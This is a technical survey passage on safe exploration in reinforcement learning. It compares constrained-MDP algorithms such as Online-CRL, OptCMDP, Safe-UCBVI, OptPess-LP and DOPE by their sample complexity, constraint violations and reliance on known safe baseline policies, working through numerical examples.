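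Safety can be defined for a whole set of state-action pairs. A set Z is *closed* if, for every pair (s,a) in Z and every state s′ that can follow it, Z contains at least one pair (s′,a′). Z is a *safe set* if it is closed and none of its pairs is harmful. A learner that starts in one of a safe set's states and uses only its pairs can therefore continue forever without harm.

When the possible transitions are known, one can find the largest safe set by elimination. On the cliff, this takes three rounds:

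1. Remove all pairs at the foot of the cliff, because being there is harmful.
2. Remove all pairs on the gravel, because each of them leads to the foot, where no pairs are left.
3. On the ledge, remove the step towards the gravel, and also the step along the ledge if the robot might slip onto the gravel.

The robot can still step inland, so it may visit the ledge as long as it turns back at once. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues also works backwards, from the last step of the episode to the first. At each step it allows only actions whose possible next states it has already classified as safe.

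### Safe islands

There might be a broad, level terrace below the plateau. The robot can drop onto it without damage and drive around there forever, so the terrace can belong to a closed safe set. But the robot cannot climb back up, so once it goes there it will never deliver another parcel.

Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands" and exclude them by requiring *returnability*, which means that from every state-action pair in the set, some policy must lead the agent back to a known safe set with certainty and without harm on the way. They use this definition in ASE, an algorithm that learns about dangerous places from similar harmless ones.

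Requiring that a robot can return is weaker than requiring that it can return without harm. If the robot drives through a ditch, scratches its camera and drives out again, it has returned, but it may have violated a hard constraint.

### Why exploration theory assumes a way back

Many exploration algorithms send the learner where it has the least data. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to every transition it has little data on. If no robot has ever been at the foot of a cliff, the bonus there is large, and the algorithm plans a path over the edge.

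Guarantees for such algorithms usually assume a communicating MDP, which *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls *ergodic*. In an ergodic MDP, a mistake wastes time, but the learner can still reach every other state afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds for physical systems. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again.

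Baumann and colleagues give another common definition, under which an MDP is ergodic only if the robot keeps returning to every state no matter which fixed policy it follows. If the foot of the cliff is a state in the MDP, no fixed policy can avoid it forever. Shi and colleagues point out that this kind of ergodicity is incompatible with a hard constraint.

When mistakes cannot be undone, there may be no good strategy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim, et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Theorists avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are reversible, that the learner gets resets or prior knowledge, or that it can ask a mentor.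 Some instead measure success against the best policy from whatever state the learner has reached, so a robot that has fallen off a cliff gets a perfect score if no action could improve its situation.

### Policies that can get home

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement on the policy. The robot starts at a home state s₀ and explores with an outbound policy πₒ. At a random time T someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy πᵣ. The robot does not know the transition model, but it has a *belief* β, which assigns a probability to each possible model. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

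P( the robot gets back to s₀ after following πₒ until T and then πᵣ ) ≥ δ,

where the probability covers the belief as well as the chances within each model. Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher δ is stricter. Moldovan and Abbeel do not set it to 1 because in most environments some unlikely sequence of events could always break the robot.

Three simpler definitions fail, as they show with small examples that carry over to the cliff.

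A list of safe states or actions cannot always define safety, because safety can depend on the whole policy. Suppose a path gives way in one crossing out of ten and strands the robot, which must get home with probability at least 0.8. A policy that crosses the path once meets this requirement, but a policy that crosses it ten times gives the robot only a 35 per cent chance of getting home, even though both use the same action in the same state. If the required probability were 1, even one crossing would be too many, and a list of forbidden actions would be enough in this example. This is why Roderick and colleagues can use sets of state-action pairs.

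A state can be unsafe even if every possible model contains a way back. Suppose two tracks lead up from the terrace. One goes home and the other ends in a fall, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the way home. Whichever track it chooses, it has a 50% chance of falling. The definition of a δ-safe policy therefore requires a single return policy for all the models together.

*Safety in the average model.* Suppose a robot's only way home is a ramp that is either always climbable, with probability 0.8, or always too steep. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the chance of return is 0.8.

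With the correct definition, even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve many famous problems that are widely thought to have no efficient solution. The proof starts from one of these, 3SAT, in which one has to choose values for true-or-false variables so that each of many clauses contains at least one true entry out of three. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the clauses into stages on a robot's way home. At each stage the robot picks one of three states without knowing the values of the variables, and it can leave that state only if the corresponding entry is true. The robot therefore has some chance of getting home only if some set of values satisfies every clause.

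### A lower bound in two planning steps

Moldovan and Abbeel get around this difficulty by computing a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan with the average model p, as in the last of the failed definitions, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The correction for a state-action pair is

σ(s,a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min( 0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a) ) ],

which is zero if the robot knows the transition exactly and negative otherwise. They prove that the corrected value is never higher than the true probability.

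For the ramp, the correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. Let v be the bound on the chance of getting home from the foot of the ramp. Each attempt incurs the penalty, succeeds with probability 0.8 in the average model and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so

v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v, which gives v = 0.6.

The true chance of avoiding failure is 0.8, and the uncorrected average model gives 1. The bound puts the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

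Planning takes two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest bound v(s) from every state. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Find the outbound policy that collects the most exploration bonus while the bound on the whole trip stays at or above δ. This is a CMDP, which linear programming can solve.

The constraint in the second step is

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( (1−γ)·v(sₜ) + γ·σ(sₜ,aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ,

where E is the average under the average model and (1−γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes at step t. Any exploration method that works with bonuses can use this constraint. The price of the shortcut is that the algorithm may reject policies that are in fact safe, so it may explore less than it could.

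After every step the robot updates its belief and plans again, with its current position as the new home. The guarantee therefore covers each plan separately, not the whole run. If each of 100 successive plans carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the robot would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting through them all. Roderick and colleagues warn about this kind of guarantee in general and require the whole run to be safe with high probability.

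In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel considered two other safety requirements. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings might have to keep its expected revenue above its costs. A robot helicopter might have to stay within ranges of speed and tilt from which experienced pilots say it would land safely if someone shut down the controls.

### Grid worlds and a map of Mars

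Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can go down any step but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the neighboring squares. A version of R-MAX, with a bonus for revealing unseen squares, went down into places it could not leave. With the safety constraint, the robot looked around first and sometimes put off a move until it had seen a way back. On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than explorers without the constraint.

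The second experiment simulated a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one, divided into squares of 20 metres. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees. It started with a rough map from satellite images and could measure heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps:

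| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious constrained rover learned more than twice as much. A constraint of 0.98 based on the uncorrected average model did as badly as no constraint. A constraint of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

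The figures come from one map, and nobody rescues the rover in this simulation. In a problem with episodes, a rover in a crater would lose only the rest of its episode, and caution might no longer be worthwhile. The rover could also measure terrain accurately, with a typical error of about two centimetres in the height of a point 20 metres away. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical that the robot can learn about places before it goes there. Roderick and colleagues point out that this requires knowing in advance how the visible features of a place determine what a move will do.

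### How many samples each rule allows

An average constraint limits how often a learner may visit a bad state. With a limit of 0.01 visits per episode, collecting 1,000 samples takes at least 100,000 episodes on average. The 2.7 billion samples that Optimistic-GMBL draws from the bad square on the three-by-three board would take 270 billion episodes. If the learner's total violation may grow like √K over K episodes, then in a million episodes it may make about 1,000 visits beyond the 10,000 allowed by the limit, if we ignore constants. A limit on the weak sum lets the learner make many of its visits early and compensate with fewer later, but under a limit on the strong sum, later episodes do not offset earlier violations.

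A hard constraint allows no samples from unsafe states, and neither does an average constraint with a limit of zero if it applies during learning. If the robot must also stay inside a closed safe set, it cannot sample the gravel either, even though the gravel itself does no damage. A returnability requirement instead allows unlimited samples from the ditch that scratches the camera, but none from the harmless terrace if the robot must be certain of getting home. Under any of these stricter rules, the learner cannot sample every state-action pair a fixed number of times, and it has to learn about the forbidden pairs without trying them.

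## Can the learner gather its samples while acting, and at what price?

A fixed quota makes the learner sample every part of a problem, including parts that no sensible plan would use. Online-CRL, the second algorithm of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, instead runs its current best plan, records what happens and plans again, so most of its data come from the parts it plans to use.

### Online-CRL step by step

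Online-CRL counts how often the robot has taken each action in each state, n(s,a), and where it landed each time. Before every episode it does the following:

1. Divide the counts to get an estimate P̂(s′|s,a) for every pair that the robot has tried.
2. Build the confidence set with the same intervals as Optimistic-GMBL, but with n(s,a) in place of the fixed number n.
3. Solve the extended linear program for the most rewarding policy that meets all cost limits under some model in the set.
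4. Run this policy for H steps and add what happened to the counts.

The intervals are now narrow for pairs the robot has tried often, but for a pair it has never tried, the data are consistent with any transition. Optimism therefore ensures that a plan exists, as in Optimistic-GMBL, and also drives exploration, as in GOSPRL.

Online-CRL's design follows two earlier algorithms for problems without constraints, UCRL-γ and UCFH, but Online-CRL updates its model before every episode. It also uses only intervals that a linear program can handle, whereas UCFH has non-linear limits on the transition probabilities.

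### Importance and knownness

The robot may never learn much about some squares, so the proof cannot require an accurate model everywhere. It asks for accuracy only where the current policy goes. The *weight* w(s,a) of a pair is the expected number of visits that the current policy makes to it per episode, and the proof neglects pairs with a weight below

w_min = ε / (4H|S|).

On the three-by-three board with H = 10 and ε = 0.2, this is one visit in 1,800 episodes. A wrong prediction of what follows a visit changes the total reward by at most 10. If the policy uses one such pair on each of the nine squares, errors on all nine pairs therefore change its expected total reward by at most 9 × 10/1,800 = 0.05, a quarter of ε.

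For the other pairs, *importance* is the weight divided by w_min, rounded up to a power of two. *Knownness* is n(s,a)/(m·w(s,a)), rounded down to zero or a power of two, where m is of order |S|H²/ε². A pair therefore needs data in proportion to how often the policy visits it. A pair that the policy visits twice per episode needs 2m samples to reach a knownness of 1, and a pair that it visits once in ten episodes needs m/10. In both cases, collecting the samples takes about m episodes.

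The plan is accurate enough if, at each level of importance, no pair has a knownness of 0, at most one has a knownness of 1, at most two have a knownness of 2, and so on. In an episode that fails this test, the policy tends to visit poorly known pairs, so their counts rise. Each pair can receive only a limited number of these visits before it moves up a level of knownness. Adding up these limits over all pairs and levels shows that the number of failing episodes is at most on the order of |S||A|m.

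### The same number of samples in different places

With m filled in, this gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, all but at most

Õ( |S|²·|A|·H² / ε² · log((N+1)/δ) )

episodes use a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best and whose expected costs exceed their limits by at most ε. As with Optimistic-GMBL, the number of constraints N appears only inside a logarithm.

Each episode supplies H samples, so the total is |S|²|A|H³/ε², the same order as for Optimistic-GMBL. On the board, both formulas give 8.1 million if we leave out constants and logarithms. But Optimistic-GMBL takes a ninth of its samples from the bad square, while Online-CRL samples the squares it visits as it follows its plans, which avoid the bad square once it has learned how from the data.

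With constants included, the formulas in the proof allow about 12 quadrillion bad episodes on the board, compared with a total of 24 billion samples for Optimistic-GMBL. Neither number is a prediction, and experiments by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues suggest the opposite ranking. They ran both algorithms on three problems and averaged each result over 25 runs. Two of the problems, on a three-by-three and a five-by-five grid, limited the number of moves to the right. The third was the board with the bad square and a limit of zero.

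Both algorithms reached the best possible reward, but Online-CRL did consistently better on reward and constraint violation with fewer samples. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute this to its frequent sampling of the important pairs. They measure violation by the expected cost of the computed policy, which excludes Optimistic-GMBL's visits to the bad square during data collection. The experiments cover only tiny grids, but they support the idea that sampling along the planned route is beneficial.

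### A loop that may never end

As printed, Online-CRL keeps running episodes while any pair has fewer than |S|·m·H visits, which on the board is about 108 trillion visits per pair. If no policy reaches some state, the loop never ends, the same reason fixed quotas failed before. The bad square is also a problem, even though the robot can reach it. Once the algorithm has learned to avoid that square, its four pairs get no more visits and the loop keeps running. The quota makes sense as a point beyond which more data about a pair are unnecessary, but not as a condition for stopping.

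The theorem bounds the number of bad episodes, so it holds whether or not the loop ends. But the user can't learn from it which episodes are bad or when the last one is over. In principle, a user could run 20 times as many episodes as the bound and then pick one of the policies at random, since at most one in 20 would be bad. This is impractical because the bound is 12 quadrillion episodes.

### Harmless until shown otherwise

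The more serious weakness concerns safety. With a limit of zero, the program may use an action if at least one model in the confidence set gives it no chance of leading to the bad square. An action the robot has never tried always passes this test.

Suppose that moving right from a certain square leads to the bad square with probability 0.2. If the counts match the true probabilities, the interval around 0.2 excludes zero only after about 520 attempts, and by then the robot has entered the bad square about 104 times. If the probability is 0.01, the robot needs about 13,000 attempts and enters the bad square about 130 times. A rarer slip takes more attempts to detect, but the number of entries changes little. In either case the robot has ruled out only one action on one square, and it has to repeat the process for every other dangerous action that looks useful.

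OptCMDP, the algorithm that introduced the extended linear program, treats costs the same way. Efroni and colleagues assume that the learner must estimate the rewards and costs too. For each cost, the algorithm plans with the lowest value that the data allow, so a state that nobody has visited is assigned zero cost. These low estimates are meant to keep the best constraint-satisfying policy among the candidates in every episode. If the algorithm overestimated a cost, it might exclude this policy and never collect the data to correct the mistake.

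The only prior knowledge OptCMDP needs is that some acceptable policy exists. It keeps both regret and violation to the order of √K over K episodes, and one episode cannot offset another in either sum. This matters for the reward too, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best policy that respects it. In an ordinary regret sum, a dangerous episode could therefore make up for one with low reward.

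Online-CRL's theorem allows even a good episode to exceed the limit by ε. With ε = 0.2, a million good episodes may include 200,000 steps on the bad square, and ten million may include two million. Under OptCMDP, the average violation per episode must shrink towards zero. But its √K bound lets the number of episodes that exceed the limit by at least ε keep growing, while Online-CRL caps that number.

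HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues calculate that the regret bound converts to a sample complexity of |S|²|A|H⁴/ε² episodes, H² times their own result. On the board, that is 81 million episodes instead of 810,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The comparison is a little unfair to OptCMDP, which allows the transition probabilities to differ from step to step and so has H times as many to learn.

### Planning with a price on cost

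*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, from February 2026, removes the extra factor |S|. The paper's algorithm returns a policy that meets relaxed feasibility, with a loss and a violation of at most ε, after

Õ( |S||A|H³ / ε² )

episodes. Like OptCMDP, it allows transitions that change from step to step. On the board, this comes to 900,000 episodes without constants and logarithms, slightly more than the 810,000 for Online-CRL. The advantage appears when there are more states. On a board of 25 squares with the same horizon, the formulas give 2.5 million and 6.25 million.

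The improvement comes from keeping the plan independent of the errors in the model. In an ordinary MDP, planning can work backwards from the last step, so the plan for step 6 onwards depends only on data from those steps. The data from step 5 are separate, so their errors are as likely to make the plan look too good as too bad, and they largely average out. A limit on the total cost rules out planning backwards, so the plan for later steps is no longer independent of the step 5 data.

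The algorithm restores the separation with the method that Vaswani and colleagues used with a generative model. It adds an adjustable penalty λ for each unit of cost, so each round of planning solves an ordinary MDP. It rounds λ to a fixed grid of values, so the proof only has to cover finitely many of these MDPs. For the episode, the algorithm picks one of the resulting plans at random.

Acting adds a further difficulty because the data also determine where the robot goes next. The algorithm therefore updates its model only when the number of visits to some pair at some step has doubled, and each update uses only the data collected since the last one. In a million episodes on the board, it makes at most about 7,200 updates, few enough for the proof to cover every possible history of the counts. Online-CRL would solve a new linear program with 3,240 unknowns before each of the million episodes.

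The algorithm is no more cautious than its predecessors. It raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs by a bonus that shrinks as the data accumulate. The bonus printed in the paper is large. For a run of a million episodes on the board, it exceeds 1 until the robot has taken the same action in the same place at the same step about 26,000 times. Until then, the algorithm can plan as if a step on the bad square had a cost of 0, even though it is given the true cost of 1. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody has shown how the method behaves with smaller bonuses.

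### Why acting need not cost more

An episode has H steps, so the relaxed bound is |S||A|H⁴/ε² samples. This is also the minimum for a learner with a generative model in an unconstrained MDP whose transitions differ from step to step. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner therefore needs no extra samples to satisfy the constraint or to reach states by acting.

This is compatible with the examples of the unreliable corridor and the hub with its hard-to-reach rim, where a single sample could take many episodes, because those examples required a set number of samples from the distant state. The new algorithm has no such quota, and as in reward-free exploration, mistakes about rarely visited states hardly matter as long as no single visit is catastrophic.

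For strict feasibility, where the returned policy must respect the true limit, the number of episodes rises to

Õ( |S||A|H⁵ / (ε²ζ²) ),

where ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost of any policy. Vaswani and colleagues had proved a lower bound of order |S||A|/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples for learners with a generative model, which therefore holds for online learners too.

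*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* compares the two results by replacing 1/(1−γ) with H. However, one result counts samples and the other counts episodes of H samples each, so converting the lower bound to episodes would divide it by H and weaken it. Transitions that change from step to step normally restore the factor of H, because they multiply the number of unknown probabilities by H. The paper states the translation without a separate proof, so the match is very plausible but not fully proved.

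### What the Slater constant does

Like the method of Vaswani and colleagues, the algorithm shifts the limit before planning. It uses C̄ + ε/2 for relaxed feasibility and C̄ − Δ for strict feasibility, where Δ = ζε/(2H).

Tightening the limit reduces the reward by an amount that depends on ζ. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the best policy uses all of it, and the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.05, so ζ = 0.05. With H = 10 and ε = 0.2, Δ is 0.0005. A robot can meet the stricter limit by following the safest policy in a randomly chosen 1 per cent of its episodes and the best policy in the rest. It loses at most 10 units of reward in each episode where it follows the safest policy, so its average loss over all episodes is at most 0.1, which is half of ε. In general, tightening the limit by Δ reduces the expected reward by at most H·Δ/ζ.

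If ζ is small, Δ has to be small too, and the learner must then know the cost of its policy very precisely. In the example, it needs an accuracy of about 0.0005 instead of 0.2, which is 400 times finer. The number of episodes grows with the square of the required accuracy, and this is where the additional factor H²/ζ² comes from. For a limit of 0.1, the formula gives these numbers on the board, again without constants and logarithms:

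| Expected cost of the safest policy | ζ | Δ | Episodes for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 9 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 36 billion |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 90 trillion |

Relaxed feasibility takes 900,000 episodes in all three cases. But with ε = 0.2 it allows a policy with an expected cost of 0.3, three times the limit. Keeping the excess below 0.01 would require setting ε to 0.01, which takes 360 million episodes.

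The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues comes from the same difficulty. If the best policy's cost is right at the limit, a tiny error in estimating that cost can make the policy look unacceptable, and switching to an acceptable one can lose a lot of reward. Liu and colleagues find the same effect in a scheme that works with any method for solving ordinary MDPs. If planning and evaluation have an error of at most f, the scheme loses at most 4f in reward under relaxed feasibility and at most 16f/(ζ(1−γ)) under strict feasibility.

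A small ζ also makes the penalty weight on cost harder to set. When every policy is close to the limit, reducing the cost a little can mean giving up a lot of reward, and the planner will do so only if the weight is large. The proof for strict feasibility therefore allows weights up to a maximum proportional to 1/ζ. Relaxed feasibility does not depend on ζ because loosening the limit adds slack.

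### Does the algorithm need a known safe policy?

The algorithm does not take a known safe policy as an input, and the theorems require only that a suitable policy exists. The paper's discussion of related work suggests otherwise, describing the method as "Building on the assumption of a known safe policy and its true constraint value". For strict feasibility, the algorithm also needs ζ as an input, but this is a single number and does not specify how the robot should behave.

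The learner still has to estimate ζ. Vaswani and colleagues use a generative model to estimate it to within a factor of two, with on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)³ζ²) additional samples. An online learner could probably do something similar by first learning to minimise the cost alone, which is an ordinary MDP problem, but it would have to act in the real environment while learning.

### A safe result from unsafe practice

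Strict feasibility does not guarantee that any particular episode during learning stays within the limit. The proof sums the violations over all episodes, so episodes below the limit cancel those above it. Early policies, based on low estimates of the cost, may exceed the limit. Later policies stay below it by about Δ, which gradually offsets the early excess.

In the example with ζ = 0.05, the bound on the net violation after k episodes is about √(36,000·k) − 0.0005·k, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It peaks after 36 billion episodes, at 18 million more steps on the bad square than the limit permits, and returns to zero only after 144 billion episodes. The real excess may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out one this large.

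The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all episodes, including any that exceed the limit. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, of which the first 100 exceed the limit by 0.045 and the other 900 stay below it by 0.005. The mixture then meets the limit exactly. A user who draws a new policy for every episode gets the promised average, but one who draws a single policy and keeps it has a 10 per cent chance of getting one that always exceeds the limit.

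### Fewer violations, but still some

One way to reduce the harm is to start with a large safety margin and shrink it as the learner gains experience. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) do this with an algorithm called FlexDOME in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Because they use the strong sum, they shrink the margin no faster than the learner's errors shrink, which keeps the total violation nearly constant however long the learning lasts. Like Müller and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME also rewards randomness and penalises large weights on the constraints (Lagrange multipliers), because oscillating policies could otherwise violate the constraints despite the margin.

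FlexDOME gives up some reward to limit violations. Its regret over K episodes grows like K^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. In simulations on small problems, Zuo and colleagues found violations close to zero in individual episodes. FlexDOME requires the Slater constant but no safe policy, and it chooses every action with equal probability in its first episode, so a serious violation can occur early even if the total violation stays nearly constant as K grows.

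Limits on single steps lead to a similar result. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) requires that the average cost of each action stay below a threshold. Its algorithm, SVAE, starts with every action as a candidate. It removes an action when even its lowest plausible average cost is above the threshold, or when the action has led to a state with no candidates left. This resembles the backwards elimination that finds a closed safe set, except that SVAE has to discover the transitions as it goes.

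SVAE assumes only that some safe policy exists from the start state. It doesn't require knowing that policy or the Slater constant. Its total violation, summed over all steps without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones, grows at worst like H·√(|S||A|K). For a million episodes on the board, this is about 60,000 over ten million steps. If every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only like a power of log K.

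Safety rules can make learning easier when they forbid the actions with unpredictable results, because the permitted actions then have steadier rewards and the learner needs fewer episodes to compare them. The regret bound for SVAE reflects this, but it also contains a term for the difficulty of recognising unsafe actions, since SVAE has to try an unsafe action before it can rule it out. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid such a term.

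## What must be known at the start for every practice run to be safe?

Suppose a robot must open one of two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a bad square with a cost of 1. In another, the doors are swapped. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart until it has opened a door, so its first policy has to be the same in both. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected cost is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, every learner therefore exceeds the limit in its first episode in at least one of the two worlds.

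Telling the robot that a safe policy exists, or that the Slater constant is 0.1, does not help, because both facts hold in both worlds. More doors make the problem worse. If only one of ten is safe, the expected cost is at least 0.9 in some world. With two doors and a limit of 0.5, the robot could meet the limit by tossing a coin, but the coin toss would then be a policy known to be safe before any learning. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, therefore call a known safe policy necessary if the constraint must hold in every episode.

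After one episode, the robot knows which world it is in and can avoid repeating the mistake. Some researchers therefore accept some harm and try to bound it. Others give the learner a safe policy to start with.

### Ruling out an action after one slip

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang bound the harm, measured as total violation. Each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if this cost exceeds a threshold τ. The robot gets a noisy measurement of a state's cost when it arrives there. The total violation is the sum of the excess over τ at every step, so safe steps never offset unsafe ones. Xiong and colleagues assume only that some policy never enters an unsafe state.

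Their algorithm, Safe-UCBVI, does the following in each episode:

1. For every state, take the average measured cost and subtract an allowance for noise, √(2·log(|S|K/δ)/n), where n is the number of visits. If the result is still above τ, mark the state as unsafe.
2. Work backwards from the last step. Forbid every action that has ever led to a marked state, and mark every state where this leaves no actions.
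3. Find the most rewarding policy among the remaining actions, with a bonus for actions that the robot has rarely tried.
4. Run this policy and add any new transitions to the list of possible ones.

The second step is the same elimination that finds a closed safe set, except that the list of possible transitions starts empty. Safe-UCBVI therefore treats an untried action as harmless, as Online-CRL does. Online-CRL can need more than 100 entries into the bad square to rule out one action, but once Safe-UCBVI has recognised the square as unsafe, one entry is enough to rule out the action at that step of the episode, because it proves that the slip is possible.

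The bound on the total violation over T steps is

Õ( √(|S|T) + |S|²|A|H² ).

The first term covers unsafe states that the algorithm has not yet recognised. If a state has passed the test after n visits, its cost exceeds τ by at most about twice the allowance, which shrinks like 1/√n. The second term covers transitions the algorithm has not seen before. There are at most |S|²|A|H of these, counting each step of the episode separately, and each can be new only once, so it can spoil at most one episode of H steps. For a million episodes on the three-by-three board with H = 10, the two terms are about 9,500 and 32,400, without constants and logarithms.

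If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, the first term shrinks to |S| divided by that gap, and the total no longer grows with T. A state whose cost is only 0.001 above the threshold takes on the order of a million noisy measurements to recognise as unsafe. Xiong and colleagues prove that, without such a gap, any algorithm with reasonably low regret on all problems must have a violation of order √(|S|T) on some of them. In their simulations, Safe-UCBVI approached the best possible reward without entering unsafe states, while algorithms for expected-cost constraints settled on policies with a low expected violation.

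### Finding all dangerous actions with limited exposure

A learner can quickly find out whether an action can do damage if it doesn't need to know how often. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with slot machines, some of which do damage with an unknown probability. The learner drops each machine as soon as it does damage, so a machine that does damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ plays on average. The number of plays on unsafe machines, called the *exposure*, is on average at most the sum of 1/μ over these machines, however long the learner goes on playing. With μ = 0.01, a machine lasts 100 plays on average, and only the last of them does damage.

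Identifying an unsafe machine takes more plays if a small probability of damage is acceptable, because one accident is then weak evidence that the machine is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 0.1. The learner can drop a machine once its record is 20 times as likely under a damage probability of 0.1 as under 0.05. This takes at most about 146 plays on average for each unsafe machine, and the learner wrongly drops a machine with a damage probability of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time.

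In an MDP, the damage may come later than the action that made it unavoidable. The algorithm therefore marks a state-action pair if it does damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The expected number of samples until it has found all unsafe pairs is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1),

where ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability and L is the longest delay before the damage shows. On the board, with ρ = 0.01 and L = 1, this is about 26,000 samples, constants included, compared with 24 billion for Optimistic-GMBL. There can be at most 36 accidents, because the algorithm never samples a pair again after it has done damage.

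However, the theorem for MDPs requires a generative model, because the learner draws its samples at random from all the state-action pairs it has not yet marked. Castellano and colleagues tested an episodic version only in simulation, on a robot driving around an obstacle in a walled square, and even there each episode started in a random state. After two million training episodes, the robot was given the new task of reaching a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs, while a standard learner succeeded in only 49 after 20,000 episodes on the task. This comparison does not count the collisions during the two million training episodes.

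Both methods suit a robot that can survive a bump. They guarantee only that the number of accidents is finite, which is not enough if one accident could destroy the robot or black out a city.

### A policy to fall back on

The alternative is to give the learner a *safe baseline policy*, one known to keep the expected cost strictly below the limit. It may earn little reward. In the door example, it would specify which door the robot should open. The *baseline margin*, C̄ − C̄_b, is the limit minus the baseline's expected cost. It determines how far the learner can depart from the baseline while still unsure of the consequences.

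For example, Bura and colleagues use a small test problem in which three numbered states form a circle. In each of the six steps of an episode, the agent either moves to the next state, at a cost of 0, or stays where it is, at a cost of 1, and earns a reward equal to the state's number. The expected cost per episode must not exceed 3. (The paper describes the reward as a cost to be minimised, but then the best policy would be never to stay, and the limit would never matter.) The best policy goes to state 3 and stays there for three steps, for a reward of 9. The baseline has an expected cost of 0.6, which is 2.4 below the limit, and an expected reward of at most 1.8.

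Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave the first algorithm for this setting with both zero violation and regret of order √K. It is called OptPess-LP, and it combines optimism about rewards with *pessimism* about costs. To the estimated cost of each state-action pair it adds a penalty that shrinks as the data accumulate:

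pessimistic cost = ĉ + (1 + H|S|) · √(Z/n),

where ĉ is the average observed cost, n is the number of visits to the pair at that step, and Z is a logarithmic factor. A policy's true expected cost is then, with high probability, no higher than its pessimistic estimate. OptPess-LP runs the baseline until the baseline's own pessimistic estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Its regret is at most

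Õ( H³/(C̄ − C̄_b) · √(|S|³|A|K) ),

plus a term that does not grow with K.

OptCMDP and Online-CRL assume that untried actions do little harm, whereas OptPess-LP assumes that they do a lot. OptPess-LP has to offset this pessimism with optimistic estimates of those actions' rewards, or the learner would never leave the baseline.

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows the expected cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, estimates costs optimistically and plans with a stricter cost limit, which it relaxes over time. It keeps the total violation below a constant however long it runs, but only when violation is measured by the weak sum. In the three-state problem, this constant is about 73,000 ignoring logarithmic factors, equivalent to 24,300 episodes at the highest possible cost.

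### DOPE step by step

DOPE, short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", adds a second kind of optimism. It first runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, K_o. In each later episode it takes these steps:

1. Estimate the transition model, rewards and costs from the counts, and build a confidence set around the model.
2. For each pair, let b be the half-width of the interval around its estimated cost or reward, and let w be the sum of the half-widths around its transition probabilities. Raise the estimated cost to ĉ + b + H·w.
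3. Raise the estimated reward to r̂ + (3H/m)·b + (H²/m)·w, where m is the baseline margin.
4. Choose the policy and the transition model from the confidence set that together give the highest optimistic reward, with the pessimistic expected cost at most C̄.

The last step is again the extended linear program. In the three-state problem, uncertainty about transitions adds 6w to the cost of a state-action pair and 15w to its reward. An unfamiliar pair therefore appears to have both a higher cost and a higher reward, and the agent uses it as much as the limit allows.

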